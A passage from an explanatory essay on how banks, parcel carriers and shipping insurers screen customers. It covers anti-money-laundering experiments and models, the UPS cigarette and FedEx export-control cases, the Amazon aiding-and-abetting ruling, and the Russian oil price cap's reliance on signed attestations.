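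TD Bank fits the theory only in part, because it was lax while it was highly profitable. Gao and colleagues also found that more profitable banks hired more people overall but not more compliance staff, which fits TD Bank better than their main argument does.

### Twelve companies looking for a bank

Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested banks directly by applying to become their customers. The relevant rules come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Under its "risk-based approach", the riskier a customer appears, the more closely a bank must check them. An earlier draft, *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), describes the experiment most fully.

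The researchers set up real companies in places with different reputations. Companies in Australia and New Zealand served as the low-risk comparison. Those in the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles suggested tax evasion, and those in Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh suggested corruption. A trust in Pakistan, and a company they were still trying to register there, suggested terrorist financing. They also had companies in Britain, Delaware and California.

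Research assistants then wrote to about 5,000 banks, covering every head office they could reach on the membership list of SWIFT, the international payment-messaging network, and a random selection of branches. Each bank received three emails, three months apart. The sender represented a consulting company that wanted an account for international transfers, and asked what it would cost, how long it would take and which documents the bank needed. The company's stated business was randomly set at more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million. Half of the emails contained an extra passage. Some of these passages mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and others said that the owner wanted secrecy and wouldn't disclose his identity.

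Everything in the emails was true, although they didn't mention the research. The owner was one of the researchers, and $30 million was the total of his recent research grants.

Banks replied to 3,532 of the 15,563 emails (22.7%). Only about a quarter of the banks had answered a harmless test question beforehand, so most of the silent banks probably never answer such emails. When the researchers telephoned a random sample of 95 banks that had ignored the test question, they got through to fewer than a quarter.

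A bank that replied and offered an account without asking to identify the beneficial owner, the real person behind the company, was in effect offering an anonymous account. Emails that were about the Pakistani entities or demanded secrecy got fewer replies and more refusals. The other differences were mostly small. Banks seemed to either accept or reject customers that looked riskier, rather than ask them for more proof. About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents didn't specify that these had to be the owner's, so an employee's passport might have been enough.

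The company's income made no significant difference. If the three amounts were equally common, each appeared in more than 5,000 emails, enough to reveal a difference of two or three percentage points in the response rate. In the abstract of the published article, Findley and colleagues describe banks as "moderately responsive to risk – though not reward" and call the effects small. The draft was stronger, emphasising how little banks reacted to risk at all. The 116 scholars of international political economy who predicted the results for the researchers expected more effects and much larger ones.

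### Routine or calculation?

Findley and colleagues think routine explains the results better than a calculation of profit against the danger of a fine. Banks making that calculation should have been keener on a company with $30 million than on one with $500,000, and warier of one that suggested terrorism or corruption. Large organisations write manuals, checklists and standard replies so that employees don't have to make a new judgement about every customer. The researchers call these routines "organizational scripts", and many of the replies they received looked like templates. Asking every applicant for a passport copy is easy to turn into a routine, but working out whether the passport belongs to the person who really controls the company is much harder.

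A 2011 review by Britain's financial regulator, cited by Findley and colleagues, suggests the same. It found that more than half of the banks it surveyed hadn't made the extra checks required for high-risk customers, and some staff explained this by saying that the customers were "very nice".

But routine does not easily explain one part of the experiment. The researchers also wrote to about 7,000 intermediaries, firms that set up companies and help them get bank accounts. Many are tiny, and some are a single person, so they should depend less on fixed procedures. Findley and colleagues expected that, if routine was the cause, these firms would react to risk more than banks did, but the intermediaries reacted even less. Calculation could explain this, because regulators rarely punish intermediaries, which gives them little reason to care about risk.

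The same team had earlier tested firms that sell shell companies, and those firms did respond to incentives. BYU reported in *No ID needed to form shell company, study finds* that the sellers were more likely to bend the rules when an email hinted at a bribe or corruption. They were more careful when the customer seemed to be a front for terrorists or the email mentioned the US tax authority. Small sellers may handle each enquiry personally, whereas a bank's first reply often comes from somebody following instructions. In their summary of the bank experiment, the researchers claim only that the results "may be consistent" with routine.

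The promised income may also have made no difference for simpler reasons. The person who answers a bank's general email address probably earns nothing from a new account. A company's turnover is a poor guide to what the bank would earn from it, and an unexpected message from an unknown foreign consultancy may not have looked like a serious offer, however large the promised income.

### How both findings can be true

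Findley and colleagues varied the customer while keeping the bank's situation the same. Gao and colleagues studied changes in the bank's situation and counted reports on people, most of whom already had accounts. A bank could treat all its applicants alike on any given day and still be more lenient with all of them after a bad year.

TD Bank shows how profit can affect screening through routine limits. Managers who wanted to save money limited alerts and staff, and employees worked within those limits whoever the customer was. An outsider who sent TD emails promising different amounts of business might not have detected this, because managers had already set the limits.

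Pay can also put pressure on employees. In an experiment described in The Conversation's *Why bankers so often fail to comply with policies and regulations*, participants whose pay depended on profit followed risk rules significantly less often than participants on fixed pay. They complied even less often when their managers and co-workers also cared mainly about profit. Their output was no higher.

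So the lack of reaction to a $30 million customer is good evidence that employees don't judge each new enquiry by its likely profit, but weak evidence on whether banks set lower standards to make more money. A direct test would check whether the banks that offered anonymous accounts in the experiment were less profitable than the others, or had recently lost income. For now, the best evidence is the shale windfall, but we can't tell from it how much of the change in reports came from laxer standards and how much from banks' need for new depositors.

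### Crying wolf

Heavier fines could correct lax reporting, but they could also cause the over-reporting that Takáts described. In his "crying wolf" model, the authorities use banks' reports to choose what to investigate. They fine a bank if they discover laundering that it failed to report, but not for reporting an innocent customer.

Suppose reporting a transaction costs a bank $1,000 in staff time. If the bank doesn't report it and it turns out to be laundering, there is a 5% chance that the authorities will find out and fine the bank $1 million. The expected fine for an unreported crime is then $50,000, so the bank saves money by reporting any transaction with more than a 2% chance of being criminal. If the fine is $10 million, that threshold falls to 0.2%.

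Now suppose the authorities can investigate 1,000 reports a year and can't tell from the paperwork which are the most serious. These figures are invented too:

| | $1 million fine | $10 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Reports about real laundering | 500 | 750 |
| Launderers found in 1,000 investigations | 100 | 15 |

The heavier fine leads banks to report 50% more launderers, yet the authorities catch far fewer. In the extreme case, a bank reports every transaction, so it has no reason to examine any of them, and the authorities learn no more than if it had reported none.

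Takáts suggested lower fines or a fee for each report. In the example, a $9,000 fee would raise the cost of reporting to $10,000 and return the bank to its 2% threshold even with the larger fine. Either remedy would need care, since a lower fine also makes it cheaper to ignore real launderers. The problem is less serious if investigators search the reports for names they already suspect, because a weak report that nobody would otherwise have read may then be useful.

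The number of US reports grew from about 840,000 in 2014 to more than 1.1 million in 2019. Brookings, in *What the FinCEN leaks reveal about the ongoing war on dirty money*, argues that the authorities receive too many useless ones. By its count, US regulators had imposed nearly $30 billion in fines since 2008 over money laundering, sanctions evasion and terrorist financing. Takáts's model would predict the growth in reports, but Gao and colleagues would also expect it if more criminals were using lax banks, and reports could also rise if banks were doing their job better. The number of reports alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

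### Lawful customers who lose their accounts

A mistaken report can waste an investigator's time, and it may also lead a bank to close the customer's account. Gao and colleagues cite a survey of 17 large US banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group. In 2017 these banks dealt with 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Law enforcement followed up about 4% of the reports (roughly 26,000), while nearly 30% (roughly 190,000) were associated with the closure of an account.

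Many of the people who lost accounts may have been guilty of something. Police can use a report without telling the bank, so hearing nothing back doesn't mean the customer was innocent. But the gap shows how often a bank acts on a suspicion that no court will examine. The bank also has little reason to keep a customer it suspects when the possible penalty is so much larger than the profit on one account.

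Mistaken suspicion can severely harm an innocent person. The University of Maryland's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist* describes a woman named Alida, whose bank treated her as a criminal. She fought this for a year while her credit rating fell, until a lawyer established that somebody had stolen her identity, probably to launder money. Nervous banks also freeze other innocent customers' money without explanation.

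Stricter rules against money laundering can also affect people who never come under suspicion. Gao and colleagues cite research by Ağca and colleagues, and by Williams and colleagues, which found that such rules could leave banks with less money to lend and so change the local supply of credit.

The same bank can be both over-compliant and lax. Closing a small customer's account costs little and leaves a record that an examiner can see, while monitoring billions of transfers properly is expensive. A bank that wants to look careful at the lowest cost may therefore turn away harmless people while large sums pass through unmonitored.

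### What the whole system achieves

The story about Alida accompanied a study by the criminologists Peter Reuter and Mirko Nazzari in the journal *Crime and Justice*. According to the University of Maryland, they found that banks fail badly at stopping money laundering and that their precautions harm innocent customers.

Estimates of the sums involved are just as discouraging. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) cites estimates that the authorities intercept between 0.1% and 1.1% of illicit funds, while compliance costs $200 billion to $400 billion a year. The United Nations has estimated that $800 billion to $2 trillion is laundered worldwide each year. The most favourable combination of these figures gives about $22 billion intercepted a year at a cost of $200 billion. All of these figures are rough because launderers conceal what they do.

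Besides allowing money to be seized, checks may deter some criminals, make laundering slower and more expensive for others, and give detectives evidence about the crimes that produced the money. These benefits could be large, but Fracassi and colleagues note there is little evidence on whether the system works. For a long time, governments mostly judged one another by the laws each had passed, which is one reason Findley and colleagues tested banks directly.

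The United States doesn't have good figures even for its own cases. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has recommended that FinCEN make its surveys of law enforcement agencies more reliable, and that the Justice Department work with other agencies on a way to produce government-wide data about how investigations end. The department agreed. Without such data, nobody can calculate how many of the million or more reports that banks and other firms file each year help convict anyone.

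## UPS and FedEx: parcel carriers answerable for what customers ship

Unlike a bank, which can see the payments it handles, a parcel carrier collects sealed boxes, and most senders never have to tell it what is inside. American authorities have nevertheless held UPS responsible for carrying untaxed cigarettes and FedEx for carrying goods that need an export licence. The UPS case is much better documented, because New York State and New York City took the company to trial. In March 2017 the federal judge Katherine Forrest set out her findings in *State of New York v. United Parcel Service, Inc*, drawing on 38 witnesses and more than 1,000 documents.

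### The 2005 agreement

By July 2010, cigarette taxes in New York City came to $6.86 a pack, or $68.60 per ten-pack carton. Shops on the state's Indian reservations sold cigarettes untaxed, which was legal only when tribal members bought them for personal use. Some businesses on or near the reservations also relied on carriers to ship cartons to customers elsewhere. A 2000 state law barred carriers from knowingly delivering cigarettes to consumers.

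New York began investigating UPS in about 2003. The company soon searched its customer database for words such as "cigarette", "smoke" and "tobacco", asked employees in the field, and identified about 400 likely cigarette shippers. UPS told them it would no longer carry cigarettes to unauthorised recipients in New York. It didn't make a similar effort again until late 2013.

In October 2005 UPS settled the investigation by signing an agreement with the state. It promised to:

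- stop carrying cigarettes to consumers anywhere in the United States;
- train its staff, so that drivers and loaders would be "actively looking for indications" of cigarettes;
- audit any shipper that it had a "reasonable basis to believe" might be sending cigarettes to consumers, which in practice meant opening parcels;
- keep a database of tobacco shippers, and suspend those that broke the rules, including any that came back under another name.

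UPS would owe $1,000 for each violation unless it could show that it didn't know and had no reason to know that the shipment was illegal.

The promise to audit mattered most because a carrier that breaks the law only by "knowingly" delivering cigarettes is safer if it never opens a box. Under the agreement, UPS was in breach if it had grounds for suspicion and did not audit, regardless of what the box contained.

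The Prevent All Cigarette Trafficking Act, which took effect in June 2010, gave UPS another reason to honour its agreement with New York. The Act barred the US Postal Service from delivering cigarettes and placed heavy obligations on other carriers. It exempted UPS from those obligations only as long as the company honoured the agreement nationwide.

When cigarette sellers could no longer use the Postal Service, many switched to UPS. In September 2010 a UPS account manager wrote that "UPS has gained a lot of tobacco business from the USPS this year". Between October and December, one business near a reservation opened 15 UPS accounts, all at the same house. Forrest wrote that the Court did "not buy" UPS's claim at trial that it hadn't connected its new customers with any particular event.

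### Warnings that UPS did not use

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) keeps a list of sellers that break the 2010 Act or haven't registered under it, and began sending it to UPS in November 2010. UPS's in-house lawyers received the list, but Bradley Cook, the director in charge of tobacco shipments, didn't get a copy until August 2013. The first list named Elliott Enterprises, a smoke shop for which UPS had opened an account six weeks earlier. UPS argued that the lists were irrelevant because it was exempt from the Act, but the exemption depended on UPS finding and stopping cigarette shippers, which the lists could have helped it do.

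When customers asked UPS about a lost or damaged package, they usually described its contents, and many of the descriptions mentioned cigarettes. On one day in April 2013, UPS logged five such enquiries about a single shipper. An employee marked another enquiry "PROHIBITED ITEM SENT TO CONSUMER". UPS had no procedure for passing this information to the people who managed the shipper's account.

Drivers also saw evidence of cigarette shipments. They collected hundreds of parcels a week from private houses and walked past signs advertising cigarettes. One manufacturer regularly used boxes stamped "cigarettes" on the outside.

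Until UPS came under pressure from the authorities, most of the training meant to alert these drivers was one short message a year. Anyone who was away that day missed it. Some employees who testified couldn't remember what it said, and others couldn't remember it at all. Forrest concluded that UPS had designed its tobacco training to "check the box".

UPS also required customers who wanted to ship tobacco other than cigarettes to sign a Tobacco Agreement acknowledging the company's rules. This kind of attestation, a customer's signed declaration that it is obeying the rules, is weak because cigarette smugglers will sign it too, and several did. In other cases, UPS's staff failed to ask for a signature or lost the form.

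The company told the court that it had carried out at least 28 audits between 2011 and 2016. Twenty-six of them came after July 2013, when New York City subpoenaed its records. The other two took place on the same day in September 2012, and both found cigarettes.

### One account executive's customers

UPS gives each customer an account executive, whose job is to win and keep business. It also expected these salespeople to find out what their customers shipped and to collect the Tobacco Agreements. They received regular reports on the revenue from each customer and a bonus that depended on sales.

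Gerard Fink managed small accounts in western New York, including those on two Seneca reservations. His accounts included eight of the cigarette businesses in the case, each of which was among his largest customers at some point. Elliott Enterprises was his largest customer in March 2012.

Fink had received a warning about this customer in November 2010, when a group calling itself the "Tobacco Watchdog Group" wrote to UPS managers naming six suspected cigarette shippers, including Elliott Enterprises. A manager forwarded the letter to Fink, who replied that he had only one account on the list, a different shop, and that he was "certain" it shipped only cigars.

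In September 2012 a driver discovered cigarettes in an Elliott shipment, and UPS closed the account. Two days later Fink opened an account for EExpress, a business at a private house. Aaron Elliott, who owned the closed account, signed the contract. EExpress sent about 2,000 parcels a month, which largely replaced the revenue Fink had lost. Fink testified that a woman there had promised him the business didn't ship tobacco but wouldn't tell him what it did ship. He said he had believed her and hadn't connected the two businesses, but Forrest didn't believe him.

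A driver reported in January 2013 that EExpress was shipping cigarettes, but UPS kept collecting its parcels for another 17 months. In May 2014, after lawyers for the city and state had pointed to the address, UPS opened one package and found coffee. A sales manager wrote to a colleague, "Dodged a bullet." Forrest thought someone at UPS had probably warned EExpress. A month later, three EExpress boxes broke open at a UPS depot and cigarettes fell out. UPS then opened 99 EExpress parcels and found cigarettes in all of them.

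It closed the account. The sales manager pointed out that this was Fink's "top account worth almost $200,000" and asked whether there was any way to get "relief", presumably from a sales target.

Fink did all this openly. His managers saw the sales figures, and some helped protect the accounts. When UPS found 12 cartons of cigarettes in a parcel from another of his customers in August 2011, it had Fink go over the tobacco policy with the customer and carried on as before. It didn't audit that customer for over a year. After the audit found more cigarettes, UPS took another month to suspend the account. Forrest attributed the delay to worry about lost revenue. Fink also helped one group of shippers open replacement accounts. After UPS closed one of their accounts for shipping cigarettes, he opened another at the same address.

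Forrest found that UPS had knowingly carried cigarettes for 14 businesses, and had failed to audit six others when it should have.

### UPS's defences

UPS's most natural defence was that it couldn't see into the boxes. Senders book well over 90% of its shipments through electronic systems, where they enter an address but not the contents. Many of the shops also sold little cigars, which UPS could lawfully carry. Their packs and cartons are so similar to those of cigarettes that Forrest had trouble telling them apart.

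The difficulty of seeing inside a box explains very little of UPS's failure, which lasted for years. It would excuse a carrier that had to inspect every parcel, but UPS had the right to open parcels and needed to check only a small sample from suspicious customers. When it finally audited a shop called Smokes & Spirits in January 2014, nine of the 15 packages it opened contained cigarettes. If the same share held for all the shop's parcels, opening just three at random would have given UPS a 94% chance of finding cigarettes.

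UPS also argued that its knowledge was scattered. The lawyers had the federal lists, customer service had the enquiries about lost parcels, and drivers had seen the signs. But Forrest followed earlier rulings and treated UPS as knowing whatever its employees had learned on the job, even if they had never told one another. She also relied on wilful blindness, counting the missing audits and unsigned Tobacco Agreements as deliberate avoidance.

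UPS's complaints about the government had a little more substance. New York had chosen not to enforce its cigarette taxes on reservations until June 2011. In April 2011, a UPS security employee told a state trooper that some customers near Potsdam seemed to be shipping cigarettes, and asked whether UPS should keep collecting their parcels. The trooper said yes, because an investigation was under way. A firm in this position faces a dilemma, because the police may want it to keep serving a suspect while they investigate. But the trooper's advice reached only a few people at one depot and affected about two months of collections. Nobody asked for the advice in writing or told the officials who supervised the agreement about it.

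UPS also said the state should have shared what it knew about the shippers. Forrest replied that UPS had ignored the names it did receive.

### What UPS changed

After the July 2013 subpoena, UPS had outside lawyers look into 540 active customers in its tobacco database. They narrowed these to 30 and then to six. Cook started using the federal lists. UPS hired more compliance staff and improved its training, and from September 2014 it investigated every new account on a reservation in the state. It also began checking the weekly volume of reservation shipments for suspicious patterns. In 2016 Cook rode along with drivers in western New York and inspected the parcels himself.

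Forrest judged that UPS was complying by February 2015, when the state and city sued, so she refused to appoint an outside monitor. The speed of the improvement weakens UPS's earlier excuses, because the boxes were still sealed and the customers still devious. UPS could have taken most of the same steps in 2010.

UPS's handling of a shop called Sweet Seneca Smokes, which opened an account in February 2014, shows what a proper check involves. A sales representative wondered whether the shop was a banned customer trying to "get back in". He compared its address and contacts with those of closed accounts, reviewed its website and asked for photographs of its cigars. Three later inspections found only lawful tobacco. The shop was the only business for which Forrest found no liability of any kind, and UPS kept it as a customer.

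The tighter checks also fall on lawful businesses. UPS argued at trial that singling out customers on reservations would be profiling. Forrest answered that the law on cigarettes is different there, and that location alone wasn't enough to justify suspicion of a particular shop. Even so, an honest craft seller on a reservation now faces an investigation that a similar business in Buffalo does not.

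### The money, and whose conflict it was

UPS said the shipments had brought in about $1 million in revenue. The state and city asked for around $800 million. Later in 2017 Forrest awarded them about $247 million, and in 2019 an appeals court cut the total to about $97.6 million.

Even if all of UPS's revenue from the shipments had been profit, it would have broken even at about a 1% chance of being caught (the profit divided by the penalty). With a 10% profit margin, the break-even chance would have been about 0.1%. UPS's real chance of being caught was surely far higher. The state had already investigated UPS once and had a written agreement with it, and state officers seized cigarettes at one of its depots in June 2011.

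UPS may have expected a much smaller penalty. It argued at trial that failing to audit a shipper was a single violation, however long the failure lasted. UPS would then have owed $1,000 for failing to audit EExpress, compared with almost $200,000 in revenue. Forrest rejected this argument because the penalty would be the same on day 300 as on day one, giving UPS a financial reason to delay the audit. She instead counted each parcel that UPS accepted after it should have audited the shipper as a separate violation. Penalties for EExpress alone could then reach up to $2 million a month.

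A company can also gain by spending less on checking its customers, as TD Bank did. Giving each of UPS's 350,000 US employees ten more minutes of training a year would cost $1.75 million at an assumed wage of $30 an hour, more than the cigarettes brought in. But the reservations in the case used only four UPS depots, and training the staff there would have cost very little.

UPS as a whole therefore had almost nothing to gain from this trade. A $200,000 account is trivial to a company of its size, but it was Fink's biggest. The revenue conflict lay mainly with him and his sales managers. Pay may not have been their main motive, since Forrest found that bonuses were a minor part of an account executive's income. The emails suggest that they wanted to meet their targets and hated to lose a customer.

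That doesn't clear UPS, which chose to give the job of screening customers to the employees who had most to lose from turning them away, and then hardly ever checked their work. Forrest thought that a lack of commitment "pervaded its corporate culture". She also noted that extra customers help a carrier fill its routes, a benefit the $1 million figure leaves out. Some of the worst lapses had no sales motive. The lawyers who kept the federal lists to themselves earned nothing by it, so neglect is the likelier explanation.

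The pressure at TD Bank came from senior executives who held down the compliance budget, but at UPS it came from much more junior employees, whom a fine on the company reaches only indirectly. Fink was still an account executive when Forrest wrote her findings. Forrest argued that "only a hefty fine" would get the attention of top executives, who would then change how the company worked. But UPS had begun to change as soon as it received the subpoena, nearly four years before she set any amount.

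### FedEx and the export list

FedEx's dispute was with the US Department of Commerce, which controls exports that could help foreign armed forces or weapons programmes. The department publishes an Entity List of foreign people and organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, the appeals court judge Patricia Millett (2022) describes two cases that FedEx settled.

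In 2011 the US Commerce Department accused FedEx of helping to break export rules six times by carrying goods to Syria, the United Arab Emirates and China without the required licences. FedEx paid $370,000. In 2017 the department alleged 53 more violations, involving aircraft parts and equipment sent to a French company that officials suspected of helping Iran's military and to a nuclear research institute in Pakistan. Both recipients had been on the Entity List for years.

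According to the department, FedEx's screening software had missed them because it flagged a recipient only when the name exactly matched the full name on the list. An abbreviation or a missing word would let a parcel through, even if the address was identical. FedEx paid $500,000 and agreed to outside audits of its export controls.

In 2019 FedEx sued, complaining that the rules made it police the contents of some 15 million packages a day even though it couldn't know what was in them.

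The complaint is fair for some violations, because whether a machine part needs a licence can depend on technical details that a courier wouldn't recognise even with the box open. But the 2017 charges concerned the recipients, whose details were printed on the labels. FedEx could have compared addresses as well as names without opening any packages.

FedEx more likely used weak software to avoid the cost of false alarms than to protect a valued customer. Nothing in Millett's account suggests that anyone there was protecting one. If looser matching wrongly flagged one package in a thousand, FedEx would have to examine 15,000 of its 15 million packages a day. At five minutes per package and $30 an hour for staff, checking them would cost $37,500 a day, or about $11 million over 300 working days. Only exports need this screening, so the true figure would be much lower, but it could still be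 well above $500,000. Each false alarm would also delay a lawful customer who had paid for fast delivery.

The 2017 settlement works out to about $9,400 for each alleged violation. A penalty of that size gives a carrier little financial reason to examine thousands of harmless parcels. But the department can also deny a company the right to take part in exports, which would be far worse for an international courier than either fine.

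### Why the court upheld strict liability

The export rules forbid anyone to cause, aid or abet a violation. The Commerce Department treats this as strict liability, meaning a carrier can be liable even if it didn't know about the violation. FedEx argued that a person can't aid and abet something without knowing about it, but the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit ruled against the company in July 2022.

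Congress has exempted the department's export decisions from the usual court review, so FedEx had to show an extreme and obvious abuse of power. Millett called this sort of claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

She gave three reasons why it failed. First, the 2018 export control law requires wilfulness for criminal penalties, but its section on civil penalties does not mention state of mind. The department's rule had once included the word "knowingly", but officials removed it in the 1980s, and Congress kept the rule in force when it passed the 2018 law. Second, the same court had decided in a 1993 case about Iran Air that the department could impose strict liability for "causing" a violation, and "causing" appears in the same sentence as aiding and abetting. Third, judges traditionally defer to the government on national security.

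FedEx objected that in ordinary civil law an accomplice must know about the wrong. Millett found the case law less settled, with some states requiring actual knowledge and others accepting a general awareness or even recklessness. She also rejected the argument that FedEx lacked fair warning, since the company had already settled two cases under this rule.

In a footnote, Millett quoted an older Supreme Court decision that when nobody meant any harm, lawmakers may place the risk on those with "at least the opportunity of informing themselves". This is the best argument for strict liability on carriers. FedEx can't open every box, but it can improve its software much more easily than the public can protect itself from a misdirected aircraft part.

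The department also softens the rule by considering blame when it sets a penalty, though not when it decides whether there was a violation. Under its guidelines, an isolated mistake caused by simple carelessness will often bring only a warning letter or no action. Wilfulness, recklessness or a pattern of violations increases the penalty. A carrier with good checks can therefore expect to pay little for the occasional parcel it misses.

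### The Amazon ruling

Two years later the same court reached the opposite result on very similar wording. Between March 2015 and March 2016, federal agents seized about 19 packages that foreign sellers were sending to Amazon's US warehouses. The packages contained meat and poultry products from China without the required certificates, and kaffir lime leaves from Thailand, which were illegal to import for sale. The sellers paid Amazon to store their goods and deliver them to buyers.

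The US Department of Agriculture fined Amazon $1 million, the most it could impose, under two laws that penalise those who "aid, abet, cause, or induce" an illegal import. Its officials maintained that it didn't matter what Amazon knew. One stressed that Amazon had a continuing business relationship with the sellers and intended to profit from it.

The court threw out the fine in July 2024. Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan (2024) explained in *Amazon Services LLC v. United States Department of Agriculture* that the Supreme Court had ruled in 2023, in a case against Twitter, that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in another's wrong. A company can't consciously take part in something it doesn't know about. Srinivasan gave the example of a cab driver who takes a thief to the shop he plans to rob, which contributes to the robbery but doesn't make the driver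 an accomplice.

He distinguished the FedEx decision in three ways. Amazon was entitled to ordinary review, so it only had to show that the department had misread the law. The FedEx ruling came before the Twitter case, when the meaning of aiding and abetting seemed less certain. And the laws on plant and animal imports have much less to do with national security. The government might still hold the sellers strictly liable, as Amazon accepted, but not a company that merely provided them with a neutral service.

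The law firm Reed Smith also points out that the Supreme Court had recently ended the practice of deferring to an agency's interpretation of an unclear law, so the Department of Agriculture's interpretation got no special weight. Many federal laws contain similar wording, according to the firm, and agencies often read them broadly. An agency that wants to hold a company strictly liable for its customers' violations now has a much stronger case if Congress has clearly said so, or if the subject is national security.

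The decision leaves Amazon with little legal reason under these two laws to find out what its sellers are importing. Amazon's contract makes the sellers responsible for obeying import rules, and its website tells them that Amazon won't act as the official importer. It collects a fee for storing and delivering the goods either way. If it inspected incoming parcels and then accepted an illegal one, it would be easier to accuse of conscious participation. Amazon could still be liable for wilful blindness, but the government would have to prove that it strongly suspected a particular seller and chose not to check.

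### Does strict liability make a firm look?

Strict liability removes the legal advantage of ignorance. If it had applied to UPS, the company's lawyers could not have hoped to limit its liability by ignoring the federal lists. UPS would have been liable for the cigarettes either way, and using the lists would have helped it avoid carrying them.

Even strict liability doesn't give a carrier a reason to spend money on checks if the expected penalty is small. FedEx was under strict liability throughout, and the department still found it using software that could miss a match if the name was slightly different. Most of the claims against UPS required the government to prove knowledge, yet UPS overhauled its checks once the authorities were clearly pursuing it. Two companies are too few to prove much, and their cases differ in other ways, but they suggest that the likelihood and size of a penalty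 can matter more than whether the government has to prove knowledge.

Strict liability also leaves carriers one incentive to stay ignorant. The Department of Commerce treats prior notice as a reason for a heavier penalty, so a carrier that reads a warning and ships the goods anyway is worse off than one that never read it. This need not worry a company that trusts its staff to act on warnings, but one that knows its sales staff will resist may prefer not to have the warning on file.

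New York's agreement with UPS dealt with the problem more directly, by penalising UPS for failing to check parcels. One of the businesses in the case, RJESS, shared an address with a shop on the federal list. When UPS eventually opened RJESS's parcels, it found only little cigars, and nobody proved that RJESS had ever shipped cigarettes. UPS was still liable for the two years in which it had reason to check and didn't. Its failure to audit other shippers left the contents of their parcels uncertain. Forrest counted that uncertainty against UPS and estimated the share of parcels containing cigarettes herself, at 95% for Elliott Enterprises and 100% for EExpress.

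Unlike strict liability, a duty like this doesn't make a carrier liable for boxes it had no reason to suspect, but it is much harder to enforce. Somebody has to establish, customer by customer, what the company saw and when it should have become suspicious. In New York that took a trial and a judgment of more than 200 pages, issued more than 11 years after UPS signed the agreement.

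## The Russian oil price cap: shipowners and insurers relying on customers' declarations

From December 2022, the United States and its allies allowed Western shipowners, insurers and banks to keep serving Russian oil cargoes only if the oil sold at or below a set price. Most of these companies would know the price only from a customer's declaration. The governments therefore relied on signed declarations, of the kind that cigarette smugglers had given UPS, as the main check on much of Russia's oil trade.

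### Why governments capped the price

In June 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European Union decided to stop importing Russian crude oil by sea from 5 December. It also planned to forbid European companies to ship, insure or finance Russian crude bound for other parts of the world. Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues (2023), in *Russian Oil Exports Under International Sanctions*, explain that the US government and others feared a sharp fall in supply, because so many tankers depended on Western insurers. The International Group of P&I Clubs (2024), an association of twelve such insurers, says its members cover about 87% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. P&I (protection and indemnity) insurance covers a shipowner's liability to others for accidents such as oil spills.

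The G7 group of rich democracies, the EU and Australia therefore made an exception to the ban. Western companies could provide services for Russian crude if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. In February 2023 the coalition added caps on refined products, at $100 a barrel for expensive ones such as diesel and $45 for cheaper ones such as fuel oil. The coalition wanted to keep Russian oil on the market while reducing what Russia earned from it.

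Insurers had the difficult task of refusing to cover Russian oil sold above the cap while still covering the rest. If they protected themselves by refusing all Russian oil, the world could run short. Governments therefore offered generous protection to companies that took part.

### Who knows the price

In Britain, the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), part of the Treasury, runs the system. OFSI's *UK Maritime Services Ban and Oil Price Cap Industry Guidance* sorts companies into tiers according to how much they know about the price:

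| Tier | Typical companies | Access to the price | Attestations under the current rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exporters, traders, brokers, refiners, importers | Direct | Give them to the companies they deal with |
| 2 | Charterers, banks financing a particular cargo | Through Tier 1 | Receive one before loading, then give their own |
| 3A | Shipowners, P&I clubs, other ship and cargo insurers | Little or none | Receive one before the contract starts, and one for each further voyage within 30 days of loading |
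| 3B | Reinsurers, banks making general loans | Little or none | Receive one before the contract starts |

Suppose a trader in Dubai buys Russian crude and has the invoice. The trader signs an attestation for the charterer, the company that hires the tanker, declaring that the oil cost no more than the cap. The charterer signs one for the shipowner, and the shipowner signs one for the insurer. On OFSI's sample form, a company can declare either that it has seen the price or that, because this wasn't practicable, it has someone else's signed attestation. The insurer may therefore hold a declaration based on two earlier ones, without anyone having passed on the invoice.

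If the oil really sold for $73 a barrel, the false declaration was worth about $9.5 million to the seller.

At first, insurers received even less. In early 2023 the insurer Steamship Mutual asked shipowners for one attestation a year, at the start of each policy, so owners were vouching for cargoes that nobody had bought yet. In the United States, a clause in the insurance policy could be enough, according to JD Supra's *Finding Safe Harbors*.

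### What the signature protects

OFSI can apply strict liability, the standard FedEx fought in court, when it fines a company for breaking the ban. The maximum fine is £1 million or half the estimated value of the breach, whichever is greater. But a company that has collected its attestations and made appropriate checks can expect to escape punishment, even if a customer falsified the documents. The US Treasury's sanctions office likewise promises that American companies that follow the procedure in good faith won't face penalties (OFAC, 2023).

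This safe harbour has limits. A company must satisfy itself that the information it receives is reliable, though OFSI does not require any particular checks. If the company has reasonable cause to suspect a breach, it must tell OFSI and withdraw its services as soon as it reasonably can, although an insurer need not abandon a tanker at sea. OFSI cites a customer's reluctance to provide price information as one reason for suspicion.

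The safe harbour turns strict liability into something close to the knowledge standard in the break-even model. An insurer with a signed form and no grounds for suspicion pays no penalty if the oil was in fact sold above the cap. If it instead asks for the invoice and finds a price of $73, it has to report the breach and end the cover, and it loses the premium. Insurers therefore have a strong reason to collect the form and little reason to look further.

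OFSI would prefer to punish the customer who lied, but the British ban applies only to people in the UK and to British people and companies abroad. A trader in Dubai or Hong Kong may not be covered. Governments can put such a trader on a sanctions list, but fining it is much harder. The system therefore protected the companies that governments could easily reach, even though the customers most likely to lie were often outside their jurisdiction.

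### Evidence of false declarations

The first good evidence came within three months. Babina, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of International Sanctions on Russian Oil Exports*, used Russian customs records to find out what buyers had paid. Crude from Russia's Pacific ports sold for about $82 a barrel after the cap took effect. The cap did not apply to around half of this crude, which travelled on tankers that didn't need Western services, but the rest should have complied with it.

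In April 2023 Hilgenstock and colleagues extended the work to the first quarter of that year. At Kozmino, a port on the Pacific, the average price was about $73, and more than 95% of the oil sold for over $60. Using data on the ownership and insurance of tankers leaving the port, they found that about 51% of shipments involved an owner or insurer from the G7 or the EU.

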